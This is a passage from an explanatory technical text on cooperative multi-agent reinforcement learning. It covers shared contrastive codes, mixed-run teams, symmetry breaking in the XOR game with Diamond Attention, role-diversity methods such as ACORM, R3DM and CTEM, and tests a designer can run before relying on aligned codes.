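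Hiding information works here because only one agent acts at a time. The teacher's extra knowledge is useless after training because the teacher is no longer there. In a team, robot 1 is still present when robot 2 acts, and what only robot 1 knows may be the team's most valuable information.

### Partners from a different training run

Robots that trained together can rely on each other's codes, but a warehouse may replace one robot with another from a different training run. Lo and colleagues tested teams mixed in this way, and the previous section gave some of their results. Each Predator-Prey team had two agents from each of two runs, and each Find-Goal team had two agents from one run and one from another. Each pairing played ten episodes for each of ten seeds. The table shows the average reward in Predator-Prey and the average number of steps in Find-Goal, where 512 is the limit and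 fewer is better.

| Pairing | Predator-Prey | Find-Goal |
|---|---|---|
| CACL with CACL | −17.2 | 469 |
| AEComm with AEComm | −37.9 | 480 |
| Positive listening with positive listening | −27.1 | 492 |
| DIAL with DIAL | −22.9 | 476 |
| CACL with AEComm | −28.5 | 472 |
| CACL with positive listening | −24.6 | 488 |
| CACL with DIAL | −28.8 | 488 |
| AEComm with positive listening | −31.6 | 440 |
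| AEComm with DIAL | −29.7 | 473 |
| Positive listening with DIAL | −22.9 | 486 |

All pairings did far worse than teams that had trained together. Among pairings of agents trained by the same method, CACL's did best. Their lead over DIAL's, the next best, was about as large as the spread between seeds in Predator-Prey and smaller than that spread in Find-Goal.

In Predator-Prey, the penalty is 0.5 points for a failed capture and 0.01 for each of at most 200 steps. If the step penalty applies to the team once per step, a team that never attempts a capture loses at most 2 points. The mixed CACL teams did much worse, losing 17.2 points, so they must have averaged about 30 or more failed captures per episode. As with the beam, the losses come from agents that commit to a joint action without their partners.

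It is unclear whether misread messages caused this, because agents from different runs may also have learned different habits of movement, such as which side of the prey to approach. Lo and colleagues did not test mixed teams of agents without messages, a comparison that would help separate the two causes.

RAIL's policy can switch from one encoder to another because both encoders trained on paired observations of the same steps. Two groups of robots could be aligned in the same way, but they would first have to work in the same place long enough to record simultaneous observations. A code learned in one run can't replace these paired observations.

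### Teams whose members must act differently

The beam task required both robots to do the same thing. But in many tasks the best plan gives each agent a different job, and a representation that makes agents alike can hurt the team.

Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, study the simplest case, the XOR game. Two agents each choose one of two actions, and they earn 1 if the actions differ and 0 otherwise. Cooperative agents often share a single policy network to learn faster. If two such agents also receive identical inputs, both choose the first action with the same probability $p$. Their actions then differ with probability

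$$2p(1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{2},$$

and a policy that always takes its favourite action never succeeds.

Alignment can create this situation. Suppose two drones see two fires from opposite sides. Their raw observations differ, so one network could send each drone to the fire nearer to it. If a perfectly aligned code replaces the observations, the network receives the same input for both drones and cannot distinguish between them.

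The solution of Patil and colleagues, Diamond Attention, gives each agent a random number between 0 and 1 at every step, which it broadcasts to the others. Each agent then ignores teammates with lower numbers but sees all the tasks. The agent with the highest number ignores everyone and chooses freely, and the others can take its presence into account. The ordering costs little. They prove that the chance of solving the game with $n$ agents and $n$ actions equals the chance that $n$ random strings of $k$ bits are all different. For three agents with one byte each, that chance is

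$$\frac{256 \cdot 255 \cdot 254}{256^3} \approx 98.8\% .$$

In the XOR game, six standard methods, including QMIX and MAPPO, succeeded half the time when they sampled their actions and never when they took the highest-rated one. Diamond Attention always succeeded. Replacing its ordering of the agents with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, lowered its results to those of the standard methods. Noise alone is evidently not enough, because both agents must know which of them comes first.

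The method failed to learn the game with five agents, where random play succeeds only 3.8% of the time. Agents trained as a pair with three actions never succeeded as a team of three. The method also requires a broadcast, so a team without a communication channel cannot use it.

Agents in real environments often already differ from one another. In a food-gathering game, Diamond Attention did no better than the same network without the ordering, because food appeared at random places and each agent had its own surroundings. Patil and colleagues warn that a team may come to depend on these incidental differences, which can disappear in a new setting. They trained on a small StarCraft-like battle and tested on a larger one without further training. The team won 49.7% of the larger battles with the ordering and none without it. On the original battle, however, it won 83.2% with the ordering and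 100% without it.

Warehouse robots have serial numbers, so they can settle such ties without randomness, for example by sending the robot with the lower number to the left fire. But alignment removes private information like serial numbers, so the policy has to receive them separately from the aligned code.

Sharing one network can also cause problems even without a contrastive loss. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that cooperation collapsed when one representation could no longer distinguish agents in different circumstances. Agents explore at different times and send conflicting signals into the same network, and more exploration made the conflict worse.

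### Contrast between roles

Some methods use the contrastive loss to push agents apart. ACORM, by Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention-Guided Contrastive Role Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the grouping by behaviour that *R3DM* uses. A recurrent network summarises each agent's history, and from time to time a clustering algorithm sorts the summaries into $K$ groups. A second encoder turns each summary into a role vector $z_i$, and the loss for agent $i$ is

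$$L_i = -\log \frac{\sum_{j \in C_i} e^{\,z_i^\top W z_j}}{\sum_{j \in C_i} e^{\,z_i^\top W z_j} + \sum_{j \notin C_i} e^{\,z_i^\top W z_j}} ,$$

where $C_i$ is the agent's group and $W$ a learned matrix.

On the StarCraft map MMM2, ACORM's groups initially matched the unit types, with marauders in one and marines in another. By step 12, the marauders had joined most of the marines to attack together, while two badly injured marines formed a separate group. By step 40, one group consisted of dead units. Over five seeds, ACORM learned fastest on the hardest maps, including MMM2. It performed worse without the contrastive loss, but still better than QMIX.

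COLA also did well on MMM2, although its loss pulls together the representations of agents that ACORM may push apart. The two methods may solve different problems, since COLA's code represents the stage of the battle and ACORM's code represents the agent's role in it. A policy could use both codes, but Hu and colleagues did not compare ACORM with COLA, so it is unknown whether the gains would add up.

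When agents start out alike, roles based on past behaviour diverge too late. *R3DM* gives the example of two drones that see nearly the same thing at the start, adopt the same role and fly to the same fire. It therefore combines ACORM's loss with a reward for roles that lead to distinct futures. One part of the reward measures how much an agent's role changes its choice of actions, and the other measures how much better a model predicts the agent's next observation when given the role.

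*R3DM* raised win rates by up to 20% on hard StarCraft maps. A version with its new reward but no contrastive loss beat ACORM, which has the loss but not the reward, so most of the improvement probably comes from the reward. Predicting further ahead lowered performance, perhaps because the model's errors add up. Final results did not differ significantly between two and eight roles, but teams with three roles learned faster than those with more. Both ACORM and *R3DM* require the designer to choose the number of roles in advance.

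CTEM (Li and Zhu, 2025, *Self-Supervised Multi-Agent Diversity with Nonparametric Entropy Maximization*) separates every agent from every other instead of grouping them. Each positive pair is two noisy copies of one agent's observations, and the negatives are its teammates' observations at the same step. Each agent earns an extra reward that grows with the distance between its encoding and those of its nearest teammates.

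Li and Zhu show the effect in a maze with a central room and four outer rooms that contain food. Four agents start in the middle and can see only the path leading down. Agents trained with QMIX crowded into the bottom room and competed for the same food, while those trained with CTEM spread out over all four. The earlier *Learning Distinguishable Trajectory Representation with Contrastive Loss* also used a contrastive loss to separate agents' trajectories. The later *Encouraging metric-aware diversity in contrastive representation space* (Li and Zhu, 2025) tries to fix a weakness of rewards based on the distance between policies, which is that they give little guidance while the policies are still similar.

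One would expect rewarding agents for being different to hurt teams whose members should act alike. Li and Zhu tested this on StarCraft maps with only marines, where concentrating fire on one enemy is a winning tactic.

| Marines against enemy marines | Win rate, CTEM | Win rate, QMIX |
|---|---|---|
| 8 against 8 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 5 against 6 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 8 against 9 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| 10 against 11 | 0.89 | 0.43 |

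CTEM did not hurt here, and it helped most on the largest map. In randomised battles, its lead over QMIX also grew with team size, from 82% against 68% of battles won with five units a side to 78% against 11% with 20. The gain may come more from exploration than from diversity, because agents rewarded for spreading out try more things early on. Marines of the same type can also stand in different places while firing at the same target, so these maps do not strictly require identical behaviour.

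In *R3DM*'s tests, CDS, a method that rewards each agent for behaving differently from all the others, led to fragmented behaviour and lower rewards on randomised maps. Grouping agents instead lets several cooperate on one job while other groups do something else, so it suits tasks with fewer jobs than agents.

### When the reward calls for different behaviour

Whether a team should diversify depends partly on the shape of its reward. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, give a test. Let $r_{ij}$ be the share of its effort that agent $i$ puts into task $j$. An inner function $T$ turns all agents' efforts on one task into a score, and an outer function $U$ combines the scores of the $M$ tasks into the team's reward:

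$$R = U\big(T(r_{11},\dots,r_{N1}),\;\dots,\;T(r_{1M},\dots,r_{NM})\big).$$

The heterogeneity gain $\Delta R$ is the best reward when agents may divide their effort differently, minus the best reward when all must divide it the same way.

The table gives the gain for two robots and two aisles, when each robot must choose one aisle.

| How the aisle scores combine | Aisle scored by its weakest effort (min) | By the average effort (mean) | By its strongest effort (max) |
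|---|---|---|---|
| The worst aisle counts (min) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The average counts (mean) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The best aisle counts (max) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top right cell, one robot is enough to clear an aisle, and both aisles must be clear. As in the XOR game, the robots earn 1 if they split up and 0 if they choose the same aisle, because the other aisle stays blocked. In the left column, clearing an aisle takes both robots, as the beam does, so they gain nothing by splitting up.

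Amir and colleagues prove the general pattern. If the inner function rewards concentration, meaning one agent's full effort counts for more than two half efforts, diversity helps unless the best uniform plan puts everyone on a single task. If the inner function rewards evenness, the gain from diversity is always zero. In a one-step game with four agents and four tasks, trained teams reached the predicted gains. In a simulated navigation task, the gain was positive only for the two combinations the theory predicts. The theory covers only a single moment of choice, and they leave open how an environment's dynamics affect the gain.

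They found that the gain from separate networks disappeared when agents with identical networks could sense each other better. Agents can behave differently with the same network as long as their inputs distinguish them. Aligned codes make this harder because they remove the differences between agents' inputs. If the policy also reads the agent's own observation, the code can indicate what is going on, such as two fires, and the observation can indicate which one is nearer.

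### What to check before relying on a shared code

A designer can test whether a code could help by training a version of the team whose agents see each other's observations while acting. If that version does much better than the team without messages, the task needs information that a code computed from one agent's view cannot supply, and a communication channel would help more.

In a simulator, we can easily measure how much reward a team loses when its agents' codes disagree by giving every agent the first agent's code and leaving the policies unchanged. In the beam example with 90% accurate codes, this would raise the average reward from 0.45 to 0.9. If the reward stays the same, either the codes already agree or the policies ignore them. Replacing the codes with ones from random moments, as in the tests of listening, distinguishes these two cases.

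Agreement should be measured on data from the place where the team will work, at the moments when the agents have to commit. An average over a whole shift hides disagreement if most steps require no decision. Beam robots with codes that are 90% accurate must split less than 16% of the time, and telling a true rate of 18% from 16% takes thousands of decisions. The margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points with 1,000 independent decisions and about 1.1 with 5,000. Consecutive steps of one episode are not independent, so the margin is wider for the same number of steps. If only a simulator is available, adding noise to the sensors until the team does worse than a fixed rule shows how much sensor error the team can tolerate.

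A developer can test whether the code has displaced private information by listing the facts that only one agent can see and that affect the best plan, then changing one of them in the simulator. If the agent's action doesn't change too, the policy needs the raw observation or a training target, such as reconstruction, that preserves the fact.

If the reward looks like the top right of the last table, a useful test is to compare a team that shares one network with a team whose agents have separate networks. If the separate networks do much better, the agents' inputs do not tell them apart well enough. Giving the agents identity numbers or a shared random number can then fix the problem, as long as these numbers bypass the aligned encoder.

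Finally, if robots will be replaced or teams merged, it is worth first pairing agents from separate training runs, with messages on and then off, and comparing the results with those of a team that does nothing. Lo and colleagues' mixed teams would have failed that comparison in Predator-Prey, whichever method trained them.
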